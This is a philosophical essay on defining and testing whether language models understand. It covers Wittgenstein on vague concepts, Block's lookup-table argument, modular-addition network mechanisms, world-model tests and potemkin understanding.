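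The logician Gottlob Frege compared a concept to an area, and held that an area without clear boundaries isn't an area at all. Wittgenstein replies that we can point and say "Stand roughly there", and people will know what to do (71). He says we don't know the exact boundaries of "game" because nobody has drawn any. We can draw one "for a special purpose", but the concept was usable without it (69). Similarly, people could measure distances in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. Their measurements were inexact, but how exact a measurement should be depends on what it is for, and a joiner doesn't want the width of a table to the nearest thousandth of an inch (88).

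Wittgenstein says that if someone draws a sharp boundary, the new concept is related to the old one but isn't what we had in mind all along (76). He compares the two concepts to a sharp picture and a blurred one. If the blurred picture shows a rough red rectangle, several sharp rectangles would match it about equally well. If its colours run into each other completely, a circle or a heart would match it just as well as a rectangle. He thinks that people who look for definitions in ethics or aesthetics are in this second position (77). "Understands" is probably somewhere between the two cases. The program that zips a novel clearly doesn't understand it, and Newton clearly understood planetary motion, but people can disagree about whether a table or an equation understands falling bodies better.

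### Testing as a special purpose

If Wittgenstein is right, we don't need a definition to check whether something understands. Teachers check every day whether children understand long division, and they could check a model in much the same way.

People who want a mathematical definition can accept all this and reply that large-scale testing of models is the kind of special purpose he had in mind. A farmer can tell a visitor that the well is about 200 paces away without defining a pace. But if two people pace out a field for sale, they need to agree on the length of a pace, or the one with longer legs will count fewer. Likewise, a program that marks a million answers can't rely on a teacher's judgement, and two laboratories that compare their models need the same pass mark.

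This is a good reply, but it supports much less than the original proposal. It gives us a reason to be exact in those tests, not whenever we discuss whether a model understands. It also allows several boundaries, because people test models for different purposes. A hospital might say that a model understands drug interactions only if it almost never makes a dangerous mistake. A school might care more about whether the model can explain them to 15-year-olds. Neither would have discovered what "understands" really means. Carnap similarly thought that several explications of a term could coexist for different purposes.

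A defender of exact definitions could find further support in remark 142, where Wittgenstein says that the use of a word is clear only in normal cases. His example is that weighing cheese to price it would be pointless if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no reason. In people, the abilities that go with understanding usually come together, so a student who can explain a rule can normally follow it. Models that explain a rule and then break it are a bit like the unstable cheese. Our ordinary use of "understands" may not tell us what to say about them, which is a reason to draw a new boundary for the word.

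### Opposite lessons for language models

*Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Penco, 2024) divides people who apply Wittgenstein to AI into compatibilists, who see him as an inspiration for AI, and antagonists, who use his work against it.

Compatibilists can appeal to Wittgenstein's remark that understanding a language is mastering a technique. If so, Penco says, it is very hard to deny that chatbots understand language. Some writers go further and argue that correct use is our only evidence that other people understand, too, so it is a mistake to demand something hidden behind a model's correct use. Wittgenstein also has a historical connection to language models through Margaret Masterman, one of the students to whom he dictated *The Blue Book* in 1933–34. She later founded a language research unit in Cambridge, where she studied word meanings through patterns in the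 contexts where words appear. Language models learn from such patterns too, on a far larger scale.

Opponents emphasise a different remark of Wittgenstein's, that "to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life" (19), roughly a shared way of living and acting. Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody can program a form of life. Wittgenstein also writes that we describe something as thinking only if it is human or resembles a human (360), and he says something similar about having sensations (281). But he adds that we also talk this way about dolls and ghosts, and that the human body comes as close as possible to being a thinking machine (359).

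The philosopher Gerard Casey, whose reconstruction Penco reports, set out the antagonists' argument like this:

1. We can say that something thinks only if it is human or sufficiently like a human.
2. Machines are not sufficiently like humans.
3. So we can't say that machines think.

Casey pointed out that the second premise rules out all machines only if it says they *can never* be sufficiently like humans. It is hard to see how anyone could know that in advance. If the premise is only about existing machines, it is a factual claim about a vague likeness and can become less true as machines change. Current models converse much more like humans than the programs of 1988, when Casey was writing, though they still have no childhood.

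Michael Franke's blog post *Wittgenstein says* argues that ChatGPT doesn't speak English because speaking a language includes making promises and greeting people. Franke imagines a society whose members want only to make the next word as predictable as possible. They would do best to say nothing or repeat one word forever. So training a model to predict words gives it no reason to greet anyone, even when it produces "hi!". Later training to be helpful adds only one of the many language-games people play. Franke suggests that a fair test for a program without a body is whether it can stay silent when silence is the right move, which ChatGPT apparently can't do.

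The test is weak evidence, since developers design chat programs to return some text after every message. The argument about training isn't decisive either, because evolution selects for leaving descendants, yet people still keep promises to strangers. Promising does raise a difficulty, though, because we can hold people to their promises but can't do much to hold a chatbot to one if it keeps no record of the conversation. Giving it a memory and tasks to finish would remove part of this difficulty, though perhaps not all of it.

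A coding agent that runs the tests when a programmer tells it to is acting on an instruction, much as Wittgenstein's builder's assistant does. But this doesn't settle whether the agent understands the instruction. Wittgenstein compares the connection between a word and a thing to a brake lever, which is a lever only as part of a larger mechanism (6). A critic can say that the agent connects words to actions but lacks the rest of what understanding requires.

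Penco is a compatibilist but thinks that people and machines use different techniques, as birds and aeroplanes do. Children learn to talk from relatively little language, together with perception, emotion and physical contact, while models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about things that people take years to reach. Penco also cites Wittgenstein's example of judging whether someone's expression of feeling is genuine, which people learn from experience and not by acquiring a technique. If some understanding is like that, understanding involves more than mastering a technique.

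### Understanding as a list of abilities

If the cases of understanding have no single feature in common, we can still describe particular cases carefully. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) does this for mathematics, starting with things that knowledge alone doesn't seem to explain, such as why mathematicians value a second proof of a theorem they already know to be true.

One of his examples comes from Diophantus. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². This always works, and we can prove it by multiplying out both sides of

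(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

The proof is correct but looks like a lucky trick. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², so the norms are exactly the sums of two squares. The norm of a product is the product of the norms. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and the norms are 5, 13 and 65. So the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

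Both proofs show that the theorem is true, but the second seems to give us more understanding. On Avigad's account, understanding mathematics means having the abilities that let us reason about it successfully. The ideas in the second proof are useful in much of number theory, so someone who has grasped them can do more than check this one result.

Avigad suggests that when we say someone understands something, we usually have a bundle of abilities in mind. He doesn't look for one ability that all mathematical understanding shares.

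| What someone understands | What we expect them to be able to do |
|---|---|
| A proof | Justify each step, and find this proof and others like it |
| The concept of a group (roughly, a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a square) | State the definition, recognise examples and come up with new ones, distinguish different types, apply theorems |
| Euclid's geometry | Read and write proofs, and recognise which inferences are legitimate |
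| Complex analysis | Solve certain kinds of problems, and state and apply the standard theorems |

The definition of a group is only one item in its row, and a child can understand the concept of a cardinal number, which we use to say how many things there are, without knowing its definition in set theory. Avigad accepts that this makes such concepts vague, open-ended and dependent on context. For example, we expect more from an expert who understands groups than from a student. He thinks this is as it should be, because the way we talk about concepts has these features too.

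People can still make individual items exact. Euclid sometimes relies on a diagram to show, for instance, that a point is inside an angle, but not to show that two lengths are equal. Avigad and two colleagues wrote down precise rules for these inferences from diagrams. A list of predicates, A₁(f), A₂(f) and so on, would replace the single predicate U(f, T). We could define and test each one separately without a rule for how many a system needs. People who want exact tests would then have most of what they need, though not a final verdict on whether the system understands.

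Avigad doesn't fit neatly on the ability-based side of Chen and colleagues' division, because he does not reduce abilities to right answers. He uses abilities to explain performance, as when the ability to add long numbers depends on adding single digits and keeping track of their places. But he leaves other fields to explain how a brain, a program or a network carries out these abilities.

We use the word "understands" partly because it lets us predict some abilities from others, which a list of abilities doesn't do. If a student can recognise new groups and apply theorems to them, we expect that she can also explain what a group is. Where such predictions are unreliable, as they often are with models, listing the abilities we have tested is safer than saying that the model understands, because a list doesn't encourage us to assume abilities we haven't tested.

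### Understanding without a single home

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer an explanation of why a model can have some of the abilities associated with understanding but lack others. They imagine a jury whose members are replaced every day and have only the notes that earlier jurors left. Some notes are expert and others superficial. The jury eventually gives one verdict, although no juror ever grasped the whole case. They compare this to a language model, in which the layers correspond to the daily panels and the numbers passed between layers correspond to the notes. They call such systems "polyphonic" because many voices contribute to each answer, and they reject the assumption that understanding must be located in one part of a system that produces all the related abilities.

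They have some good evidence for this picture. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the answer was around 92 and another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, and found several sets with little overlap.

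Queloz and Beckmann conclude that two common inferences about models are mistaken. A model that doesn't use a reliable mechanism researchers found earlier may be using another equally good one. And its method may be reliable as a whole even if part of it is a crude shortcut, as in the addition example.

Queloz and Beckmann also reinterpret one of Mancoridis and colleagues' potemkins. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme. Asked to complete a poem whose first line ended with "out", it ended the third line with "soft", and then correctly said that these words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that the model may have had what it needed but failed to use it when writing the poem. As they point out, we can't tell from the answers alone.

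Queloz and Beckmann disagree with people who think it doesn't matter whether models understand as long as their answers are good. They give the example of a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model and has to decide whether to trust it. Even if the model scored 95% on a benchmark, it might have relied on shortcuts that fail in this case. The doctor could look at how it did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she is trying to find out. So she needs to know about something in the model that persists from case to case, such as whether it tracks the causes of disease or whether its answers to related questions fit together. Philosophers have proposed these same properties as accounts of understanding, so she is asking whether the model understands, even if she doesn't use the word.

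The example shows that such questions matter in practice, but not that doctors always need answers to them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works, because they could see that it worked. A track record was enough for ordinary uses of aspirin, and it may be enough for those of a model. The argument is more convincing for unusual cases, where a track record is weaker evidence. Someone could also accept the doctor's questions but drop the word "understands" and ask about each property separately, as Avigad's approach would allow.

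Queloz and Beckmann also argue that purely mathematical descriptions can't distinguish trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones, because a model multiplies and adds numbers in both cases. This is true of a bare description of the arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out a mathematical definition that picks out only some patterns in the arithmetic, as Freeborn's structural maps are meant to do.

Although they deny that understanding is found in any one place, they give it a single definition. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case when it correctly applies "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls its answer. Sound circuitry is internal machinery that reflects the relevant structure of the subject closely enough to be reliable. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the machinery is, from its hold, which is how reliably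 the machinery controls what the model does. A model with deep understanding and a weak hold could make as many mistakes as one with shallow understanding and a firm hold, but the two models would need different remedies.

The definition is in ordinary English, and it leaves people to judge how close a match must be and which interpretations of a network's internal states are legitimate, so it is unsuitable for an automatic pass-or-fail test. Its purpose is to help people decide when to trust a model. Someone with another purpose, such as deciding whether a model deserves credit for a proof, might define understanding differently.

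## Whether understanding belongs to the function or to its mechanism

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding by the mechanism inside a model, while Leyton-Brown and Shoham define it by the model's answers. Such definitions can conflict when two systems give the same answer to every possible input but work differently inside. Suppose one of them understands a target T and the other doesn't. Both compute the same function f, so the predicate U(f, T) has the same value for both and is wrong about one of them. A longer test wouldn't help, because even a test with every possible input only tests f. Passing it could be excellent evidence of understanding but not a definition of it.

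So the dispute is about whether such a pair is possible. The two systems have to agree on every possible question, not just those in a test. LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the imaginary systems that predict how far objects fall, don't qualify, because only EQUATION can give the distance for a fall of 2.37 seconds.

### Every sensible conversation on tape

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the best-known example of such a pair. Block writes about intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, but people make the same argument about understanding.

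A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, a machine picks a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine picks one that begins with A, B and C and prints the next sentence, and so on. In another version, the programmers store exactly one reply for each point in each conversation, so the machine computes a function from the conversation so far to the next reply.

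This machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. If the programmers predicted Aunt Bertha's replies perfectly, she and the machine would compute the same function for conversations of up to an hour, although she is intelligent and the machine isn't.

Block claims only that some mechanisms rule out intelligence, not that every intelligent system must work like us. He thinks that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently. He says that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and wishes he could say more about what this is. Definitions of understanding by internal structure are attempts to describe this richness in more detail.

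One objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop thinking Jones is a genius when we learn his method, so good performance can already be misleading under our ordinary concept of intelligence. This is true, but Jones would lose if he played a single opponent. Someone who thinks intelligence depends only on the function can say that we changed our minds because we learned how he would do in other games. The story doesn't show that two systems with the same function could differ in intelligence.

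Another objection is that Aunt Bertha could carry on after an hour, while the machine would run out of tape. Block answers that the programmers could prepare the machine for a test of any length, and that people don't last forever either. One could reply that a person with unlimited memory and no need for rest could go on indefinitely. But Block points out that this reply requires us to distinguish a person's memory from the mechanisms that process language, which is already a theory about what happens inside the person.

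*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If this is right, the machine doesn't behave like an intelligent person, and we can't use the example to draw conclusions about systems that do.

### The size of the table

Block's machine would be absurdly large. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) is

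50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

Nearly all of these are gibberish, so a list of sensible conversations would be much shorter. But Block roughly estimates that the list for an hour of conversation would still have 10^1,500 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

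Scott Aaronson discusses a similar table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and uses it mainly to argue against Penrose. Because the table is finite, a computer could in principle pass any conversational test of limited length. People who think that no computer could pass must therefore argue that it would need too much time or memory.

Aaronson also describes a reply that others have made to Searle, which works equally well against Block. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 increases the number of possible texts from about 10^4,699 to about 10^9,398. A program that fits inside a real computer therefore can't work by looking up replies in such a table. To explain how it converses sensibly, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. We can therefore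 infer little about any program people could actually run from our confidence that the table understands nothing. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to say whether it is correct.

The reply suggests an amended definition, under which a system understands T if it answers well enough within certain limits on time and memory. The memory limit is essential because a look-up table could easily satisfy a limit on time alone. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a system with enough memory can reduce its computing to a minimum.

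Block considers a similar amendment, which he credits to Daniel Dennett, and objects to it. He thinks anyone who adopts it concedes his point, because it sets a condition on how a system produces its replies. He also finds it unclear how strict the condition should be. If a system only has to keep the resources it needs manageable for the length of the test, a cleverly shortened table might pass. If those resources must never grow exponentially, people might fail, since human thinking may rely on methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks. He also objects that the amendment is ad hoc.

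The last complaint seems too strong, because we already take time into account when we talk about knowledge. Aaronson's example is the largest prime number known in 2011, which was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also picks out one number, and a simple program would eventually find it. But nobody would have said in 2011 that we knew this second prime. Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number and no comparable method for the second.

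Block is partly right that the amendment concedes his point. The predicate becomes U(f, r, T), where r is the resources a system uses, so it no longer depends on the function alone. But we can measure r with a clock and a count of memory chips, without learning anything about the system's method. Two systems that compute the same function and are equally fast and compact get the same verdict, however differently they work. This won't satisfy anyone who holds a model-based account of understanding.

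Block addresses such compact systems by imagining a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body to work out what that person would type. It can simulate a year with the same equations as an hour, so the resources it needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the simulation. Block believes the computer is arguably not thinking, though he admits his case is incomplete. Intuitions are much less clear here than about the tape. A detailed enough simulation of a brain would also preserve the brain's structure, so some people who define understanding by structure might say the computer does understand.

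A limit on memory also doesn't exclude tables for small subjects. Addition modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so the complete table fits on a few sheets of paper. We can't dismiss such a table as impossible, and we can compare it with real networks that do the same job.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add modulo 59. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs and kept only the networks that got all the other pairs right. These networks hadn't all learned the same method.

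Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Some then added the angles of the two numbers, a rotation-based method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers and checks which line through the centre it lies closest to.

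An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The point midway between 1 and 3 lies on the line that joins 2 and 8, and so does the point midway between 6 and 10. Both pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and a midpoint on this line indicates a sum of 4. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are harder to get right. The networks made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

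The scores that each network gave to possible answers helped the researchers identify its method. A network using Pizza gives the correct answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, whereas the distance between them doesn't affect the scores under Clock. The researchers restricted one network to a single circle at a time and compared its scores with those that each method predicts. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Networks tended to learn Clock if they made heavy use of attention, a component that lets them multiply one input by another. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also found the Pizza algorithm in networks trained on modular addition.

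The Clock and Pizza networks give the same final answer for every possible pair of numbers. If we count only those answers, the networks compute the same function by different mechanisms. But a language model's function, f_θ: V* → Δ(V), returns probabilities. If we compare the networks' probabilities, they compute different functions, and an observer could distinguish them from their outputs.

It's hard to see why a network using one method would understand modular addition better than a network using the other. How different the methods are also depends on how closely we look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it. For example, a number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided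 by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. In the networks, different groups of neurons supply the partial information. One group in a Pizza network responds to roughly every fourth number.

People who think understanding depends on mechanism therefore have to say how detailed a description of the mechanism should be. If they want to say that both networks understand modular addition and the table doesn't, they need a description general enough to cover Clock and Pizza but specific enough to exclude the table.

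### Two networks that draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with a more striking internal difference. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. A small network draws each image by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. After many generations, users had bred a network that draws a skull. For the second, Kumar and colleagues started with a network of the same design with random parameters and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull.

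Since the only input is a position in the image, Kumar and colleagues could draw each neuron's response at every position as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures become symmetrical early on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, they are an irregular patchwork until the final layer, where the symmetry first appears. Changing one parameter of the bred network can make the skull wink or open its mouth wider, while similar changes to the trained network produce meaningless distortions. The researchers selected parameter sweeps that showed each network at its best, but they also published the rest. They found the same contrast for two other images.

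They conclude that the bred network "does know" that the skull is symmetrical, and they call the trained network's skull an "imposter". They describe the two images as "effectively identical", which allows for small differences, and the comparison covers only a grid of pixels. Both networks can also take positions between the pixels or outside the frame, where training didn't require them to agree. So the functions are nearly equal on that grid, but they haven't been shown to be equal everywhere.

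Even if the grid were the whole domain, someone could object to the conclusion about knowledge, because changing a parameter produces a new network that computes a different function. The experiment shows that the bred network has more orderly neighbours than the trained one. This could make it easier to teach the bred network to draw other faces, since learning also changes parameters, but Kumar and colleagues present this as a hypothesis.

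If they are right about learning, people who define understanding by behaviour could count a system's response to further training as part of its behaviour. The two networks would then behave differently, and we could judge them differently without looking inside. This is a reasonable way to broaden the idea of behaviour, but the definition would then depend on more than f. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent when we observe them but different when we intervene on them. The interchange interventions of causal abstraction also test for differences of this kind, though they depend on restricting which maps researchers may use.

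Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar faults. When they asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it was right three times out of three, but it was wrong every time when the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but we can't tell from its correct answers alone whether it has acquired a single method for counting any kind of object or has separate methods that now cover more kinds.

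### A map of Manhattan

Two systems can also seem to have the same function only because the test is too easy. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied models trained on sequences from a "world" with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a city, the states are intersections and the moves are turns. Let L^W(q) be the set of legal continuations from state q, and let L^m(s) be the set of continuations that model m allows after sequence s. The model has recovered the world if

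L^m(s) = L^W(q)

for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

The obvious test, checking whether the model's next move is legal, can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and ignores the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

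The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and not from the other. A better test should look for such continuations, which may be several moves long. Suppose column 1 holds 998 discs on one board and 996 on another, while the other columns are the same and nearly empty. Any single move is legal on both boards, but dropping three discs in column 1 is legal only on the second.

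Vafa and colleagues use this idea in two ways. They check whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. For routes that end at different intersections, they check whether the model finds the continuations that are legal from only one of them. Since a language model gives every continuation some probability, they count a continuation as allowed only if its probability is above a chosen threshold.

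The researchers tried this on models trained to predict turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and the models usually found the shortest route between two places. But the new tests showed that the models were far from recovering the map. The researchers reconstructed the street maps implied by the models' outputs and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models were also much worse at planning routes when the researchers introduced detours.

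These models matched the true map only on the usual inputs, so the study does not test whether two systems with exactly the same function could differ in understanding. The definition of recovery also depends only on the function, so a complete table of legal continuations would satisfy it.

But the study is evidence against the idea that looking inside a model always tells us more than testing its behaviour. The models' internal states appeared to encode the taxi's current location, which someone might have taken as a sign that the models had learned the map. Vafa and colleagues found the fault using only the sequences that the models allowed.

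### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is open to research. The most useful result would be a proof that, for a given subject, any system that answers correctly within set limits of time and memory must contain a particular structure. People who define understanding by that structure would then agree with those who define it by performance within those limits, at least for that subject.

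A proof like this is probably a long way off for broad subjects such as conversation. Aaronson points out that nobody can yet prove even well-defined conjectures about the resources that computation requires, such as P ≠ NP. The evidence from networks is mixed. The modular addition networks may share a method at a general enough level of description, but the two skull networks look very different inside, even though they have the same design and almost the same output.

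Discoveries about people could also matter. Block suggests that "intelligence" may work like the name of a natural kind, such as gold, and refer to whatever kind of processing goes on in us, provided it isn't too simple. He allows that if people turned out to work like his machine, then on some theories of reference he would have to call the machine intelligent. He isn't worried, because the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against people working that way. But there might be no single kind of processing behind everything we call understanding. In that case, we couldn't settle what the word refers to by studying ourselves.

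The rest of the dispute is about which concept of understanding to use. Two people, like Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, could know exactly how a network and a complete table add modulo 59 and still disagree about whether only the network understands modular addition.

They could still give reasons for their choices. A bank that only needs the sums, perhaps to check account numbers for typing errors, can use either system and has no reason to look inside. An engineer who wants to adapt the system to add modulo 61 might find the network's method useful, but if she started with the table, she would have to fill in a new one from scratch.

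## What a finite test can settle

People who define understanding by the function alone can test a system without looking inside it, but they have to work out which function it computes from a finite number of questions. The best-known version of this problem is in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which turns Wittgenstein's example of a pupil continuing a number series into an argument about addition.

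### Plus and quus

Suppose Nina has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells her that, to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should say 5. According to the sceptic, Nina has always meant quus by "plus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All of Nina's past sums fit quus as well as plus. She could reply that she learned a method, such as pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same number as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 marbles or more, in which case it gives 5.

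Kripke's main question is whether any fact about Nina makes it true that she meant plus. He doesn't think it helps to say that she was disposed to answer 125. Some people are disposed to forget to carry the one, and we say they add badly, not that they mean something else by "plus".

A trained model raises only part of this puzzle. Its parameters fix its response to every input, so there is a fact about whether it favours 125 or 5 even before anyone tests it, but we can't infer which from its past answers. If it favours 5, we can't determine from the function alone whether the model is adding badly or computing quus well. Real models can go wrong in a similar way. In Sato's test, GPT-5.2 correctly judged every string of up to four digits but got 11000 wrong.

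We can count the functions that fit a set of answers. If a subject consists of N yes-or-no questions, there are 2^N ways to answer them all. After a system has answered k of them correctly, the number of functions that fit its answers is

2^(N−k).

If a test has 20 yes/no questions, 2^15 = 32,768 possible functions answer the first five correctly, and only one of them answers all 20 correctly. Exactly half of the 32,768 give yes as the answer to the sixth question. So if we treat every function as equally likely, five correct answers are no evidence about the sixth, and even 19 correct answers are no evidence about the twentieth.

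This doesn't conflict with Leyton-Brown and Shoham's sampling bounds, which hold whatever function a system computes, because those bounds concern only how often the system is wrong and rely on picking the questions at random. A function that is wrong on 10 of the 20 questions has about a 1.6% chance of correctly answering five different questions picked at random, while a function that is wrong on just one has a 75% chance. A short random test can therefore give us good evidence that a system isn't wrong about half the time, but not that it computes exactly the right function. It also gives us no evidence about questions outside those 20.

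A tester can learn more from a few answers only if they know in advance that the system's function belongs to a smaller class, one that excludes most of the wrong functions.

### When two questions are enough

Suppose we want to know whether Maya knows who is old enough to vote in a country where the minimum age is 18. We could ask her about every age from 1 to 20. But if we already know that she believes in some minimum age, her answers must be "no" up to a certain age and "yes" from then on. There are 21 functions with this pattern, called threshold functions, including the one that says nobody on the list can vote. If Maya says that a 17-year-old can't vote and an 18-year-old can, only the correct function fits her answers.

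If we knew nothing about Maya, 2^18 = 262,144 functions would fit the same two answers, including some in which babies can vote. The choice of questions also matters. If we had asked about 5-year-olds and 20-year-olds, 15 threshold functions would have fit her answers.

Computer scientists call a pair of questions like 17 and 18 a teaching set, because their answers are enough to teach the whole rule. In general, S is a teaching set for the correct function f* within a class F if f* is the only function in F that gives the right answer to every question in S. In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns define the "teaching dimension" of a class as the number of examples needed to teach its hardest function. For our threshold functions it is 2. For the class of all functions on 20 questions it is 20, because the answers to the other questions don't determine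 the answer to one the teacher leaves out.

A small class of functions can still be hard to test. Suppose exactly one of 20 keys opens a door. Showing someone that this key works also tells them that the other 19 don't. If it is also possible that none of the keys works, the class has only one more function, but conveying that function requires showing that all 20 keys fail. A tester who is slightly wrong about which mistakes are possible may therefore need a much longer test.

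What we know about a network's mechanism can also narrow the class. Suppose researchers establish that a network which adds modulo 113 always returns the remainder of

ca + db + e

after division by 113, where a and b are the inputs and c, d and e are fixed whole numbers from 0 to 112. The answer for the pair (0, 0) gives e. The answers for (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give c and d. If c and d are both 1 and e is 0, the network adds correctly, and three questions have settled this for all 12,769 pairs. Without the formula, three correct answers leave the other 12,766 pairs open. Researchers usually establish such formulas by examining a sample of cases, though, so at some point they too have to generalise.

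### Exams written for people

Mancoridis and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why exams work for people but may not work for language models. As before, f is someone's interpretation of a concept and f* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations people might have, and F_l is the set language models might have.

A keystone set is a smallest set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S is equal to f*. In Goldman and Kearns's terms, it is a minimal teaching set for the correct interpretation within the human class. A few questions can be enough to reveal a mistake because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways.

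A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets every question in a keystone set right but f ≠ f*. The questions it gets wrong are called potemkins, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways that people can. If a model has potemkin understanding, the keystones it passed aren't a valid test for models.

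The condition is stricter than necessary. Keystones would also work if models could make only some of the mistakes people make, since the test already rules out all the human ones. They could even work if models made mistakes that people don't, as long as the questions happened to catch them. The test would fail if a model could make a mistake that people never make and the questions don't catch. For example, asking whether people aged 17 and 18 can vote is a good test for Maya, but it would miss the error in a system that answers both correctly and also lets babies vote.

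Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But a hospital that looks at medical exam results mostly wants to know how well the test-taker will treat patients. When a person passes, we infer this from the result by relying on what we know about people's mistakes.

The framework is clear but hard to apply, because to prove that a set of questions is a keystone set, we would need a list of every way people could misunderstand the concept. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the paper gives no way to prove that a set is sufficient. In practice, Mancoridis and colleagues had to choose their keystones by judgement.

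### Thirty-two concepts

They chose definitions, on the grounds that we trust people who can clearly define a haiku to know what one is. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

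- **Classify.** The model says whether an example is an instance of the concept. The examples included entries in poetry competitions too recent to be in the training data, games written by doctoral students in economics, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generate.** The model produces an instance that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
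- **Edit.** The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one. It might have to fill in the missing part of a haiku.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. It then had to name a length that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked, but its answer was outside that range.

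Mancoridis and colleagues report a "potemkin rate" for each task, the share of questions that models got wrong about concepts they had defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first number isn't an ordinary error rate. Someone who tossed a coin would get half the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean "as bad as guessing". The models really got about 27% of those questions wrong. (The conference version of the paper gives 0.44 instead of 0.55, but its own figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

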